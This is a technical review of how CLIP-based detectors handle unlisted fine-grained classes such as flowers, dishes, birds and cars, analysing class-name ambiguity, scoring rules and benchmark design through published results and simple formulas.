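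With ViT-B/32, the new names raised accuracy on Oxford Flowers from 68.0% to 76.6%. Common and rare flowers both improved, with rare ones rising from 50.6% to 58.8%. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on Stanford Cars and 2.1 on Oxford-IIIT Pets, but by only 0.1 on dishes and 0.2 on birds. The original dish names were presumably already the ones people use. Birds still had the lowest accuracy of the five datasets, which must have a cause other than their names.

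OpenAI's CLIP was trained on private data, so developers cannot count synonyms in it. Counts from LAION are probably a fair substitute. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between concept frequencies in four public collections, despite large differences in size and selection. Parashar and colleagues also found that OpenAI's model has trouble with classes that are rare in LAION.

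A synonym cannot help when people use one word for two classes. Oxford Flowers has separate classes for geraniums and pelargoniums, but many people call both geraniums. Most captions use the word this way too, so CLIP's vector for "geranium" is likely to match both flowers. If a test includes geraniums among the known classes and holds out pelargoniums, the detector will tend to accept the pelargoniums.

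### Similar text vectors and missing visual details

The text vectors of sibling classes can lie close together even when the class names are clear and common. The class prompts use the same sentence template, and the names may share words too. For instance, nine of the 102 flower names end in "lily". Captions also tend to use the same words, such as "garden" and "bloom", alongside the names of different species.

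The effect on the similarities follows from geometry. Let $t_a$ and $t_b$ be the text vectors of two classes and $v$ the image vector, all scaled to length 1. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between the two text vectors and $\varphi$ the angle between $v$ and the difference $t_a - t_b$. Then

$$s_a - s_b = v \cdot (t_a - t_b) = \sqrt{2-2c}\,\cos\varphi$$

The square root is 0.63 when $c$ is 0.80 and 0.32 when $c$ is 0.95, so the closer pair of names produces half the gap in similarity for the same angle $\varphi$. A small variation between photographs is then enough to reverse the order of the two classes.

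The same equation applies to an unlisted flower. Let class $a$ be the tree mallow, which is unlisted, and class $b$ the mallow, which is listed. A photograph of a tree mallow might fit its own name best, but the detector can only compare it with the listed names. Its highest similarity, to "mallow", is therefore $s_a - s_b$ lower than the correct name would have given. The closer the two text vectors are, the smaller this gap is, and the harder the photograph is to distinguish from one of a known class.

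When Parashar and colleagues collected synonyms for class names, ChatGPT suggested "big cat" for "tiger", which CLIP could easily confuse with another ImageNet class, "tabby cat". They therefore kept only synonyms whose text vectors were closer to their own class name than to any other, a step they call crucial to their results. Their example shows that CLIP can confuse related names, but it doesn't show how close the flower names are to each other.

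The image vectors could also contribute to the low flower accuracy. If the captions never mention the spots in a foxglove's throat, training may not preserve them. The table allows a rough test of this, because ViT-B/16 divides pictures into smaller patches than ViT-B/32, which should help with small features. Accuracy with ViT-B/16 was higher by 5.3 points on dishes and 3.4 on birds, but by only 1.2 on flowers. Lost visual detail is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low flower accuracy.

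Another experiment by Parashar and colleagues supports this. They took up to 500 images per class from LAION, chosen by their captions, and trained a linear classifier on the unchanged ViT-B/32 image vectors. It reached 78.0% on flowers, only slightly more than the 76.6% achieved with better names alone, so much of the missing accuracy on flowers came from using the wrong names. On birds it reached 73.1%, compared with 64.0% for better names. The image vectors of birds evidently contain information about the species that is missed when they are matched to names. Classifiers trained on properly labelled images can test this more directly.

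Dish names also have an advantage over flower names because many of them describe what is in the picture, as do the Food-101 classes "French fries", "chocolate cake", "grilled salmon" and "seaweed salad". CLIP could match a photograph of chocolate cake to its name fairly well from its general knowledge of chocolate and cake, even with few captions that name the exact dish. The word "snapdragon", by contrast, doesn't describe the colour or arrangement of the petals. Some dish names, such as "bibimbap" and "croque madame", describe nothing to someone who has never met the words, but they have fewer competing meanings than "thorn apple".

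### What a longer prompt changes

Parashar and colleagues also compared several class prompts for ViT-B/32. On flowers, the bare class name gave 63.8%, and adding "a photo of" raised this to 66.5%. OpenAI's templates, which mention the category in phrases such as "a type of flower", gave 68.0%. On dishes, the same changes raised the figure from 80.1% to 80.3% and then 80.9%. The category words help CLIP choose the right meaning of "bird of paradise", but a better name for the flower helps much more.

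Adding "a type of flower" to the prompts should have even less effect on detecting unlisted flowers, because the phrase is equally true of known and unknown species. It could help reject a tree mallow only by making the individual names on the list more precise.

Richer descriptions have had mixed results. Compared with OpenAI's templates, CuPL, which uses a language model to write several visual descriptions of each class, lowered accuracy to 65.8% on flowers and 79.5% on dishes. It raised accuracy by less than a point on pets and cars. The clearest gain was on textures, from 54.5% to 59.1%. Describing a surface as striped or dotted practically defines its class, whereas "pink petals on a long stem" fits dozens of flowers.

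*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models* reports that detailed captions with a small error often scored higher than correct single-label prompts. The models were sensitive to how closely a text's level of detail matched that of their training captions. A detector that uses long descriptions for some classes and short names for others could therefore get different similarity scores for reasons unrelated to the photograph. A description that is almost right for an unlisted flower may also score very well.

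### How wording and image noise affect detection

These experiments all measured classification, but Lee and colleagues tested how changes to prompts and images affect detection. They used CLIP ViT-B/16 with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as known and four collections of wildlife, scenes and textures as unknown. Their detector added 1,000 prompts for outside concepts, such as "an unrelated object", to match the number of known classes. Before any changes to the prompts or images, it averaged an AUROC of 92.6% and an FPR95 of 32.9%.

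The image test applied noise and blur of increasing strength to both known and unknown images. AUROC stayed nearly constant for most types of noise and blur. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, lowered AUROC more, though the drop was usually still moderate.

In the prompt test, Lee and colleagues rewrote the prompts for the known classes with synonyms, paraphrases and different sentence structures, and left the outside prompts unchanged. They then measured how far the text vectors had moved from the originals. AUROC tended to fall more when the vectors moved further, with a correlation of about −0.42, and they describe some of the losses as substantial. Distance accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the results, so the direction of a change probably matters more than its size. For example, replacing "thorn apple" with "datura" also moves the text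 vector, but it improves the match.

Lee and colleagues go further and call the detectors highly fragile to text errors, but the evidence for that is weaker. Varying the length and vocabulary of the outside prompts did change their results, but that doesn't test typing mistakes or deliberate attacks.

The resilience to image noise may also not extend to fine-grained classes. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the zero-shot accuracy of the same size of CLIP dropped from 66.7% on ImageNet to 25.5% on corrupted ImageNet pictures. Their corruptions may have been more severe than those of Lee and colleagues, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But a noisy picture of a forest still looks unlike the objects in ImageNet, even if noise has removed the details that distinguish one kind of dog from another. A detector needs similarly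 fine details to reject an unlisted flower.

Lee and colleagues did use fine-grained datasets in another experiment, with Oxford-IIIT Pets, Food-101, CUB-200-2011 and a collection of dog breeds as the known sets. They added the broad category to the outside prompts, so for pets, a match with "a photo of a pet" counted as a sign that an image was unknown. AUROC fell and FPR95 rose on all four datasets. This makes sense because, in the pets dataset for example, every known image is a photo of a pet and matches the new prompt well. The unknown images came from other datasets, so the experiment does not show how the category word would affect a test with held-out breeds.

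### Larger and newer encoders

More training data help common names more reliably than rare ones. Parashar and colleagues compared ViT-B/32 models trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many pairs:

| Dataset | Common names, 400M | Common names, 2B | Rare names, 400M | Rare names, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 80.4% | 82.0% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| Oxford Flowers | 70.0% | 75.6% | 50.6% | 50.5% |
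| CUB-200-2011 | 69.1% | 73.0% | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 81.1% | 87.0% | 72.9% | 82.5% |

The larger collection did not improve results for rare flowers, although rare birds and cars gained about 9 points each. The rare group has only about 20 flower species, so a few names that stay ambiguous even with more data could hold down the average. For example, the dahlia name "bishop of llandaff" does not become clearer if captions about bishops increase along with captions about dahlias.

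Larger models may do better on rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues tested 40 CLIP models on the 290 rarest concepts across the training collections, including the tropical kingbird and eggnog. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Among the high-capacity models, though, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet accuracy rose.

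Better encoders have brought only small improvements in average detection performance. Lee and colleagues ran their detector with six encoders, again with ImageNet as the known set. OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 averaged an AUROC of 93.4%, compared with 92.6% for its ViT-B/16. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, trained on LAION-2B, averaged 90.8%. The encoders differed widely on particular types of unknown image. At the FPR95 threshold, ALIGN, a similar model from Google, accepted only 4.6% of the wildlife images, while OpenAI's ViT-B/16 accepted 23.8%. ALIGN did worse on textures, accepting 60.7% compared with 47.4% for OpenAI's model.

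That comparison does not include SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model from Google, or CLIP models trained on photographs of plants and animals. The specialised models are the more interesting candidates for a flower identifier, because their training data include many more pictures labelled with species names. Showing that they solve the problem would require a test with some species held out, not just higher accuracy on the listed flowers, because a model that recognises mallows more accurately may or may not give a tree mallow a lower score.

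## Tests against unrelated images

The easiest test of a detector treats every class in a fine-grained dataset as known and takes the unknown images from unrelated datasets. A food classifier, for example, has to reject images of forests and fabrics, so it matters little whether CLIP can distinguish steak from filet mignon.

Most papers use the same four sets of unknown images, which Huang and Li (2021) assembled in *MOS* for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. They sampled 10,000 images each from iNaturalist, SUN and Places, and used all 5,640 images in Textures. The iNaturalist images show 110 classes of plants. SUN and Places contain scenes, and Huang and Li picked 50 categories from each, such as forests and icebergs from SUN. Textures contains close-ups of surfaces.

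Cao and colleagues tested the class-name scores on these images with CLIP ViT-B/16. The table gives averages over the four unknown sets.

| Known classes | MCM: AUROC | MCM: FPR95 | MaxLogit: AUROC | MaxLogit: FPR95 | Energy: AUROC | Energy: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 99.43% | 1.86% | 99.28% | 2.37% | 99.02% | 3.52% |
| CUB-200-2011 | 98.66% | 7.10% | 99.95% | 0.19% | 99.95% | 0.20% |
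| Stanford Cars | 99.89% | 0.08% | 99.98% | 0.07% | 99.97% | 0.13% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 99.62% | 1.69% | 99.95% | 0.14% | 99.94% | 0.17% |
| ImageNet-1K | 90.77% | 42.77% | 83.59% | 69.08% | 79.57% | 82.21% |

At the FPR95 threshold, MCM accepts fewer than 2 in 100 unrelated images when the known classes are dishes, compared with about 43 in 100 when the same model is used with ImageNet's 1,000 general classes.

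### Why narrow lists make detection easy

All 101 prompts of the food classifier describe food, so a photograph of ramen fits every one of them to some degree, unlike a photograph of an iceberg. The detector therefore only has to recognise food, without identifying the dish. This shortcut is not available with ImageNet, because its classes include animals, vehicles, buildings and even a few landscapes, such as seashores and valleys, and almost any photograph resembles at least one of them.

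Longer lists make detection harder for ordinary classifiers. Huang and Li trained classifiers on between 50 and 1,000 ImageNet classes and scored images by the largest softmax probability. FPR95 on the iNaturalist plants rose from 21.02% to 63.36%. But each added ImageNet class makes the list broader as well as longer, and breadth seems to matter more than length for CLIP. With the lists of birds and cars, which have about 200 names each, MaxLogit still accepts fewer than 0.2% of the unrelated images.

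Some apparent errors with ImageNet are correct answers. Lu, Lai and colleagues (2025) point out in *FA* that SUN contains a significant number of images that belong to ImageNet classes. SUN's scenes are much less likely to have as their main subject a bird or car from the classes of a fine-grained dataset.

### Why MaxLogit beats MCM on birds

MCM accepts 7.10% of unrelated images when the known classes are birds, while MaxLogit accepts only 0.19%. This is because MCM at temperature 1 roughly measures the largest similarity minus the mean similarity over all the names. In an invented example, a photograph of a listed warbler has a similarity of 0.30 with its own name and an average of 0.27 with the 200 bird names, while a photograph of a forest has a highest similarity of 0.17 and an average of 0.14. MaxLogit separates the two easily, with scores of 0.30 and 0.17. MCM cannot separate them,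 because subtracting the mean leaves a margin of 0.03 for both and removes the evidence that one of them shows a bird.

If this explanation is right, adding some names of things other than birds should repair MCM. With 100 such names, each with a similarity of 0.16 to both photographs, the mean falls to 0.233 for the warbler and rises to 0.147 for the forest. The margins become 0.067 and 0.023, so the warbler clearly scores higher. Cao and colleagues ran essentially this experiment, adding 100 names suggested by a language model to the denominator of the softmax, and average FPR95 on birds fell from 7.10% to 0.33%.

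They also tried oracle labels, the true names of the unknown classes, which no deployed system would have. Adding the names of the Places scenes lowered FPR95 for birds against Places from 6.66% to 0.29%. Cao and colleagues use this pair of datasets to argue that a detector needs more than the known names. But MaxLogit reaches 0.35% on the same pair with the known names alone, so MCM's weakness there comes from the choice of score rather than from missing names.

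MaxLogit does worse than MCM on Food-101 only because of Textures. On the other three sets, its FPR95 averages 0.38%, versus 1.13% for MCM. On Textures, its FPR95 is 8.33%, about twice MCM's 4.04%. A close-up of a rough or glossy surface may look somewhat like food in general without resembling any particular dish. That would raise all 101 similarities together, which would increase MaxLogit's score but leave MCM's low, because MCM depends on the margin between the highest similarity and the average.

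A few of these acceptances may be correct, because one of the 47 categories in Textures is "waffled" and waffles are a Food-101 class. Each category has 120 images, so "waffled" makes up 2.1% of the set, and some of its images probably show real waffles. Oracle labels reduce FPR95 for Food-101 on Textures to 0.59%, but that test would count a photograph of a real waffle as correctly rejected if it matched "waffled" better than "waffles".

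With ImageNet's list of class names, MCM is clearly the better score. The names have no common subject, so the part of the similarity that they all share, which MCM cancels, probably depends more on an image's style or framing than on whether its class is on the list.

### Flowers against wild plants

Lu and colleagues ran these tests on Oxford Flowers, which Cao and colleagues did not include, and also used ViT-B/16. Their detectors learned from 16 labelled photographs per class, so they should do better than a detector built from class names alone. The baseline, CoOp, replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from those photographs. FA, their proposed method, trains its prompts to match the photographs more closely than the original wording does. They scored both methods with MCM and with GL-MCM, which adds the score from image patches, and averaged the results over four runs.

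| Known classes | Method and score | FPR95, iNaturalist | FPR95, SUN | FPR95, Places | FPR95, Textures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers | CoOp, MCM | 30.90% | 1.84% | 3.18% | 2.14% | 97.67% |
| Oxford Flowers | CoOp, GL-MCM | 33.32% | 2.56% | 3.96% | 4.29% | 97.48% |
| Oxford Flowers | FA, MCM | 20.96% | 0.46% | 1.47% | 0.82% | 98.63% |
| Oxford Flowers | FA, GL-MCM | 22.63% | 1.17% | 2.88% | 2.95% | 98.29% |
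| Food-101 | CoOp, MCM | 2.29% | 2.02% | 2.25% | 4.74% | 99.19% |
| Food-101 | CoOp, GL-MCM | 0.43% | 0.81% | 0.75% | 4.44% | 99.47% |
| Food-101 | FA, MCM | 0.57% | 0.12% | 0.14% | 1.63% | 99.81% |
| Food-101 | FA, GL-MCM | 0.10% | 0.03% | 0.06% | 1.87% | 99.84% |

Every method accepts between a fifth and a third of the iNaturalist images as known flowers, but under 5% of each of the other sets. The food detector does not have this problem with the iNaturalist plants because they are unrelated to its classes. For a flower detector, they are near novelty, like the fern shown to the flower identifier, and plants in bloom are close to fine-grained novelty. An average AUROC of 97% or more largely hides this weakness because it combines the one hard set with three easy ones.

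ImageNet gives the opposite pattern. When MCM uses ImageNet's class names, iNaturalist is the easiest of the four sets, with an FPR95 of 30.92% compared with 57.85% for Textures, presumably because few of ImageNet's classes are plants. Whether a set of unknown images is unrelated depends on the class list, and Huang and Li chose the four sets with only ImageNet in mind.

Detection also struggles on FGVC-Aircraft, a dataset of aircraft models. CoOp scored with GL-MCM accepts 64.31% of the iNaturalist images and 42% to 54% of the other three sets, so resemblance to plants cannot be the reason. Switching to FA scored with MCM lowers the iNaturalist figure to 7.07% and the others to below 2%, which suggests that the learned prompts and the patch score caused most of the problem. The same switch leaves the figure for Oxford Flowers at 20.96%.

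EuroSAT, a set of small satellite images of land, does even worse. CoOp with MCM averages an AUROC of 48.25%, slightly below chance, and only 31.95% on iNaturalist, where the detector usually scores the plants as more in-distribution than the satellite images. EuroSAT's class names include "forest" and "herbaceous vegetation", which describe an ordinary photograph of plants better than they do a blurry satellite image. A narrow list of class names therefore makes detection easy only if the known images match their names well and the unknown ones don't.

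### Possible overlap between the two plant collections

Some of the plants counted as wrongly accepted might belong to Oxford Flowers classes. Huang and Li selected their 110 plant classes by hand from more than 5,000 iNaturalist species of plants and animals, and required only that the classes be absent from ImageNet-1K. They could therefore have included species in Oxford Flowers, so overlap is possible but not established. Matching names is not enough to check for it, because iNaturalist's species have scientific names and any species of wild rose would belong to the Oxford class "rose".

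The published scores limit how much overlap could explain. Suppose that a share $q$ of the unknown images really show listed flowers and score like other photographs of known flowers. Each of them would outscore about half of the known images, and the threshold would accept 95% of them. Even a detector that made no other mistakes would then have

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}, \qquad \text{FPR95} = 0.95\,q$$

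CoOp with GL-MCM has an AUROC of 92.25% on iNaturalist, so $q$ can be at most 15.5%, or about 17 of the 110 classes if they are equally large. That much overlap would produce an FPR95 of 14.7%, less than half of the 33.32% that Lu and colleagues measured. For FA with MCM, which has an AUROC of 95.23%, overlap can account for at most 9.1 points of the 20.96% FPR95. These limits would be higher if iNaturalist's photographs of listed species scored lower than Oxford's but still above the threshold. Unless that effect is large, most of the accepted plants are real errors.

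Even a small overlap matters when scores are near 100%. CIFAR-100, the set of 100 everyday categories, has classes for poppies, roses and sunflowers, all of which also appear in Oxford Flowers. If a test treated CIFAR-100 as entirely unknown, 3% of its images would have the wrong status, and by the formula above a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of only 98.5%. (CIFAR-100's pictures are just 32 pixels wide, so its sunflowers might score lower than that assumes.)

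Meyer (2023), in *On the Potential and Limits of Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested MCM with CLIP ViT-B/32 on 12 datasets, including Food-101 and Oxford Flowers. The others include birds, cars, clothing, traffic signs, textures and handwritten digits, but no general collection of plants. Meyer found that detection from class names generally works well when the known and unknown images come from distant domains, but is less reliable for similar classes that CLIP has difficulty telling apart. Good results for flowers against digits or traffic signs are compatible with Lu and colleagues' poor results against plants, because nothing in the digit or traffic sign datasets looks much like an unlisted flower.

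### Scores near the ceiling

Newer detectors leave little room for improvement on these tests. *NegRefine* (2025) compares three methods that add negative labels: NegLabel and CSP, which choose words unrelated to the known classes, and its own method, which uses a language model to filter a list of such words. The table shows their average FPR95 on the same four unknown sets. It also includes EOE, the method by Cao and colleagues that asks a language model for suitable names.

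| Known classes | EOE | NegLabel | CSP | NegRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 0.65% | 0.41% | 0.35% | 0.34% |
| CUB-200-2011 | 0.12% | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.35% |
| Stanford Cars | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 0.07% | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.09% |

The remaining differences are weak evidence about which detector is better. On birds, NegRefine does worse than CSP, mainly because it wrongly accepts about 104 of the 10,000 Places images as birds, compared with 37 for CSP. But with ImageNet-1K as the known set and a harder mix of unknown images, NegRefine has the lower average FPR95, 30.12% compared with 34.47%. The explanation above for the near-perfect scores also appears in *NegRefine*, which describes birds, cars, pets and food as narrow domains that are easy to tell apart from the four unknown sets.

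A method that rejects nearly all of one set of unknown images can accept most of a harder set. With ImageNet's classes as known, NegRefine accepts 1.47% of the iNaturalist plants but 61.96% of NINCO, a collection of 5,879 images from 64 classes. People checked that every NINCO image belongs to no ImageNet class, so mislabelled test images cannot explain the gap.

A detector that ignores species would probably pass the standard tests for a fine-grained bird classifier too. If it only compared each photograph with the prompt "a photo of a bird", it should still rank almost every bird above almost every forest, iceberg and woven fabric. But it would do no better than chance at telling a listed warbler from an unlisted one, with an AUROC of about 50%. A score of 99.95% against unrelated images is therefore good evidence that an app can reject photographs that aren't of birds, but it doesn't measure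 how well the app detects unlisted species.

The low FPR95 values also don't show whether the method can reject an unlisted dish. An FPR95 of 1.86% for dishes means that nearly all the plants, scenes and textures score below a threshold that 95% of known dishes reach. An unlisted dish must score below the same threshold to be rejected, but it resembles food much more than an iceberg does.

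## Tests against held-out flowers and dishes

A food classifier has to do more than recognise food to reject an unlisted dish. Cao and colleagues tested this by holding out classes from four fine-grained datasets, again using CLIP ViT-B/16. They randomly split the classes into 50 known and 51 unknown dishes, 18 known and 19 unknown pet breeds, 98 known and 98 unknown cars, and 100 known and 100 unknown birds. They did not include Oxford Flowers, so the results for flowers come from other work.

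### Results for dishes, pets, cars and birds

Each cell gives AUROC first and FPR95 second.

| Score | Food-101 | Oxford-IIIT Pets | Stanford Cars | CUB-200-2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 91.75% / 43.38% | 84.88% / 63.92% | 68.71% / 83.99% | 67.51% / 83.58% |
| MaxLogit | 90.79% / 41.73% | 88.49% / 65.66% | 74.80% / 72.18% | 73.00% / 76.89% |
| Energy | 89.97% / 44.95% | 88.34% / 68.51% | 73.82% / 73.78% | 72.11% / 76.13% |
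| CLIPN | 88.89% / 43.33% | 86.92% / 53.90% | 82.25% / 53.33% | 74.65% / 73.54% |

MCM, MaxLogit and energy need only the class names. CLIPN also needs a second text encoder, trained on a large collection of captioned images, so that it can use prompts containing "no".

At the FPR95 threshold, MCM accepts 43% of photographs of unlisted dishes but fewer than 2% of unrelated images. For cars, it accepts fewer than 0.1% of unrelated images but 84% of unlisted cars, not far below the 95% that random scores would give. Of the four classifiers, the car classifier has the best FPR95 on unrelated images and the worst on unlisted classes.

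Detection performance drops much less when the unknown classes are only related to the known ones. Cao and colleagues also took ten everyday categories from ImageNet as known, including horses and container ships, and tested them against 20 related categories, including zebras and canoes. MCM reached an AUROC of 98.71% and an FPR95 of 5.00%. With the two sets swapped, the figures were 97.87% and 17.40%, still far better than for the held-out dishes.

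### Why held-out dishes are easier to detect than birds and cars

A held-out class is especially hard to reject if a near-identical class is on the list. Suppose a class has $m$ near-identical siblings in the whole dataset. If half the classes are known, the chance that at least one sibling is on the list is about

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m$$

This is 50% for one sibling, 88% for three and 97% for five. Filet mignon has one obvious sibling in Food-101, steak, and edamame has none. Car classes can have many more. Stanford Cars labels combine manufacturer, model and year, as in Meyer's example "Audi RS 4 Convertible 2008", so several similar Audis can be on the list when this one is not.

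A few pairs of near-identical dishes don't explain all the errors on Food-101. If a share $q$ of the unlisted dishes scored exactly like known dishes and the detector made no other mistakes, AUROC would again be $1 - q/2$. MCM's AUROC of 91.75% would then mean $q$ was 16.5%, or about 8 of the 51 dishes, and FPR95 would be only about 16%. Cao and colleagues measured 43.38%, so images of many other unlisted dishes must also score above the threshold.

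The results fit better if the scores of known and unknown images form two overlapping bell curves. If the curves have the same width and their centres are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{FPR95} = \Phi(1.645 - d)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Working backwards from MCM's AUROC gives the following separations.

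| Dataset | Separation $d$ | FPR95 predicted from $d$ | FPR95 measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 1.96 | 37% | 43% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 1.46 | 57% | 64% |
| Stanford Cars | 0.69 | 83% | 84% |
| CUB-200-2011 | 0.64 | 84% | 84% |

The gap between the scores of known and unknown dishes, relative to the spread of the scores, is about three times the gap for birds. The prediction is nearly exact for birds and cars but too optimistic for dishes and pets, perhaps because images from a few known classes match their class names poorly and lower the threshold.

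Dish names also work better with CLIP than bird names do. CLIP matches photographs of listed dishes to the right name much more often than it does photographs of birds, so a photograph of a known dish is more likely to be clearly more similar to one name than to the others.

### MaxLogit and MCM on held-out classes

MaxLogit's AUROC is higher than MCM's by 5.5 points on birds, 6.1 on cars and 3.6 on pets, and lower by 1.0 point on dishes. Its lead on birds and cars is surprising. Against unrelated images, MaxLogit benefited from keeping the part of the similarity that all bird names share, which shows whether there is a bird in the picture. That part should be less useful in the held-out-class test, where every picture shows a bird.

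De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, confirm that MCM at a high temperature measures the largest similarity minus the mean. Replacing MCM with this simple difference changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points on their main benchmarks. MaxLogit and MCM therefore differ almost entirely in whether they subtract the mean similarity $\bar{s}$. Subtracting it changes the spread of the scores as follows:

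$$\text{Var}(s_{\max} - \bar{s}) = \text{Var}(s_{\max}) + \text{Var}(\bar{s}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_{\max}, \bar{s})$$

The spread shrinks only if the covariance is more than half the variance of the mean, so photographs with a high average similarity to all the bird names must also tend to have a high best match. A bird seen only in outline might break this pattern, because it could match every bird name moderately well and none closely. Subtracting the mean would then add noise. Alternatively, known birds may have a slightly higher mean than unknown ones, in which case the subtraction removes useful information. The published averages are compatible with either explanation.

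Energy's AUROC is within one point of MaxLogit's on all four datasets. Cao and colleagues probably computed energy at a low temperature, because at temperature 1 it would rank images by their mean similarity to the known names. A known dish's own name makes up only one-fiftieth of that mean, far too little to produce an AUROC of 90%.

MaxLogit's lead on birds and cars may not carry over to other datasets. De la Jara and colleagues compared seven detectors on 17 known datasets and found that the ranking changed repeatedly from one dataset to the next. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. CLIPN was similarly inconsistent in Cao and colleagues' test, with the highest AUROC on birds and cars and the lowest on dishes.

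### Adding the true names of the unknown classes

A detector can mistake an unlisted dish for a known one because it lacks the dish's name and can only compare the dish with the names of others. Alternatively, CLIP may be unable to tell the two dishes apart even with both names available. Cao and colleagues' experiment with oracle labels helps separate these causes.

The share of MCM's shortfall from a perfect AUROC that the names recover is

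$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{MCM}}}{100\% - \text{AUROC}_{\text{MCM}}}$$

| Dataset | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, oracle labels | Shortfall recovered | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 91.75% | 97.79% | 73% | 43.38% | 11.34% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 84.88% | 95.58% | 71% | 63.92% | 29.17% |
| Stanford Cars | 68.71% | 83.71% | 48% | 83.99% | 58.31% |
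| CUB-200-2011 | 67.51% | 81.42% | 43% | 83.58% | 61.23% |

Missing names account for most of the shortfall on dishes and pets. On cars and birds, more than half of the shortfall remains when the detector has every name, and the detector still accepts about 60% of the unlisted cars and birds. The simplest explanation is that CLIP cannot reliably match these photographs to the right names. For everyday ImageNet categories, oracle labels reduced FPR95 to 0.20% in both directions, so CLIP can tell a horse from a zebra almost perfectly when it has both names.

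The percentages are only a rough guide to how much each cause contributes, because they compare oracle labels with MCM, and MaxLogit does better than MCM on three of the four datasets without any extra names. If the baseline is whichever of MCM and MaxLogit has the higher AUROC, the recovered share stays at 73% for dishes but drops to 62% for pets, 35% for cars and 31% for birds, so the names explain even less of the trouble with birds and cars.

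The shares also depend on AUROC's scale, where the last few points before 100% are the hardest to gain. On the bell-curve scale, the oracle labels increase the separation $d$ by 0.88 for dishes, 0.95 for pets, 0.70 for cars and 0.62 for birds. The labels therefore help all four datasets by broadly similar amounts. Most of the difference between dishes and birds existed before the detector received the labels, and birds need a much larger improvement than the labels provide.

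Some of the remaining errors may come from the scoring rule. Cao and colleagues' own method, which adds names suggested by a language model, subtracts a quarter of the best added name's probability from that of the best known name. If they scored the oracle labels the same way, the ranking at temperature 1 depends approximately on

$$s_{\text{known}} - 0.25\,s_{\text{added}} - 0.75\,\bar{s}$$

where $s_{\text{known}}$ and $s_{\text{added}}$ are the highest similarities to a known name and to an added name, and $\bar{s}$ is the mean over all the names.

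This rule could go wrong even when CLIP matches each flower to the right name. In an invented example, a photograph of a tree mallow, which is unlisted, has a similarity of 0.31 with "mallow", 0.32 with the added name "tree mallow" and 0.28 with the average name. For a listed mallow, the corresponding similarities are 0.31, 0.305 and 0.29. The rule gives the tree mallow 0.020 and the listed mallow about 0.016, so it rates the unlisted flower as more familiar. Comparing the two best matches directly would have put the flowers in the right order. Some of the apparent failure to recognise flowers could therefore come from not making full use of the names.

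A detector without the oracle labels can also outperform one that uses them. CLIPN accepts 53.33% of unlisted cars without being given their names, while the detector given those names accepts 58.31%. CLIPN's additional training apparently provides useful information that the names alone lack.

A correct name can still be a poor label if captions more often use a different one. For example, captions use "datura" more often than "thorn apple" for the same flower. The resulting errors remain in the oracle results and look like failed recognition, although a better synonym could remove them.

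The results come from a single CLIP model and, apparently, a single random split of each dataset. A different split could change the figures noticeably, especially for pets, where only 18 breeds are known. When Meyer repeated a similar test with ten random splits per dataset, the standard deviation of MCM's AUROC averaged about 3 points. Variation of this size could easily reverse the one-point difference between MCM and MaxLogit on dishes, but not the 24-point difference between dishes and birds.

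### Results for held-out flowers

The evidence for flowers is thinner. Meyer's master's thesis at the University of Hamburg includes Oxford Flowers among its 12 datasets, but not Food-101. Each split treats 40% of the classes as known and the rest as unknown, which gives about 41 known and 61 unknown flower species. The thesis uses CLIP ViT-B/32, while Cao and colleagues used ViT-B/16 in their test.

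Meyer compares MCM with an earlier method, ZOC, and with a logistic regression. ZOC uses a text decoder, which Meyer trained on captioned photographs, to generate words that might describe each image. It adds these words to the known class names and measures how much of the total probability goes to the added words. For a photograph of an unlisted flower, the decoder might generate words such as "petals" or "purple", which then take probability away from the listed species. The logistic regression is trained on CLIP's image vectors, using all the labelled training images of the known classes.

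Averaged over the 12 datasets, AUROC was 71.7% for MCM, 72.7% for ZOC and 81.8% for the trained classifier. These averages include handwritten digits and traffic signs, on which MCM and ZOC did little better than chance, so they are not good estimates for flowers. The thesis's appendix gives separate figures for each dataset:

| Dataset | MCM | ZOC | Logistic regression on a larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
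| Oxford Flowers | 77.3% | 81.6% | 92.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 64.5% | 73.9% | 77.6% |
| CUB-200-2011 | 63.9% | 72.4% | 75.3% |

All three methods detect held-out flowers better than held-out cars or birds, by at least 7 points. MCM's result for flowers is the third best of the 12 datasets, behind two collections of everyday objects.

The exact MCM figures are less certain. The MCM results in the appendix average 69.3% over the 12 datasets, not 71.7%, so they apparently use a different version of the score or a different temperature. Meyer's versions of the score averaged between 69% and 72%, which suggests that the choice shifts the average by a few points. The choice also affects the comparison with ZOC. ZOC and MCM differed by at most about 5 points on any dataset in the main comparison, but ZOC leads by more than 8 points on both cars and birds in the appendix.

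The trained classifier's 92.4% suggests that CLIP's image vectors contain much more information about flower species than comparing them with class names reveals. Part of its 15-point lead over MCM must come from the larger encoder, so the training alone adds less than 15 points. On birds, the trained classifier reached only 75.3%, less than the 81.42% that Cao and colleagues got with oracle labels on a smaller model. The splits differ, but the result fits the view that birds remain hard to detect with any of these methods.

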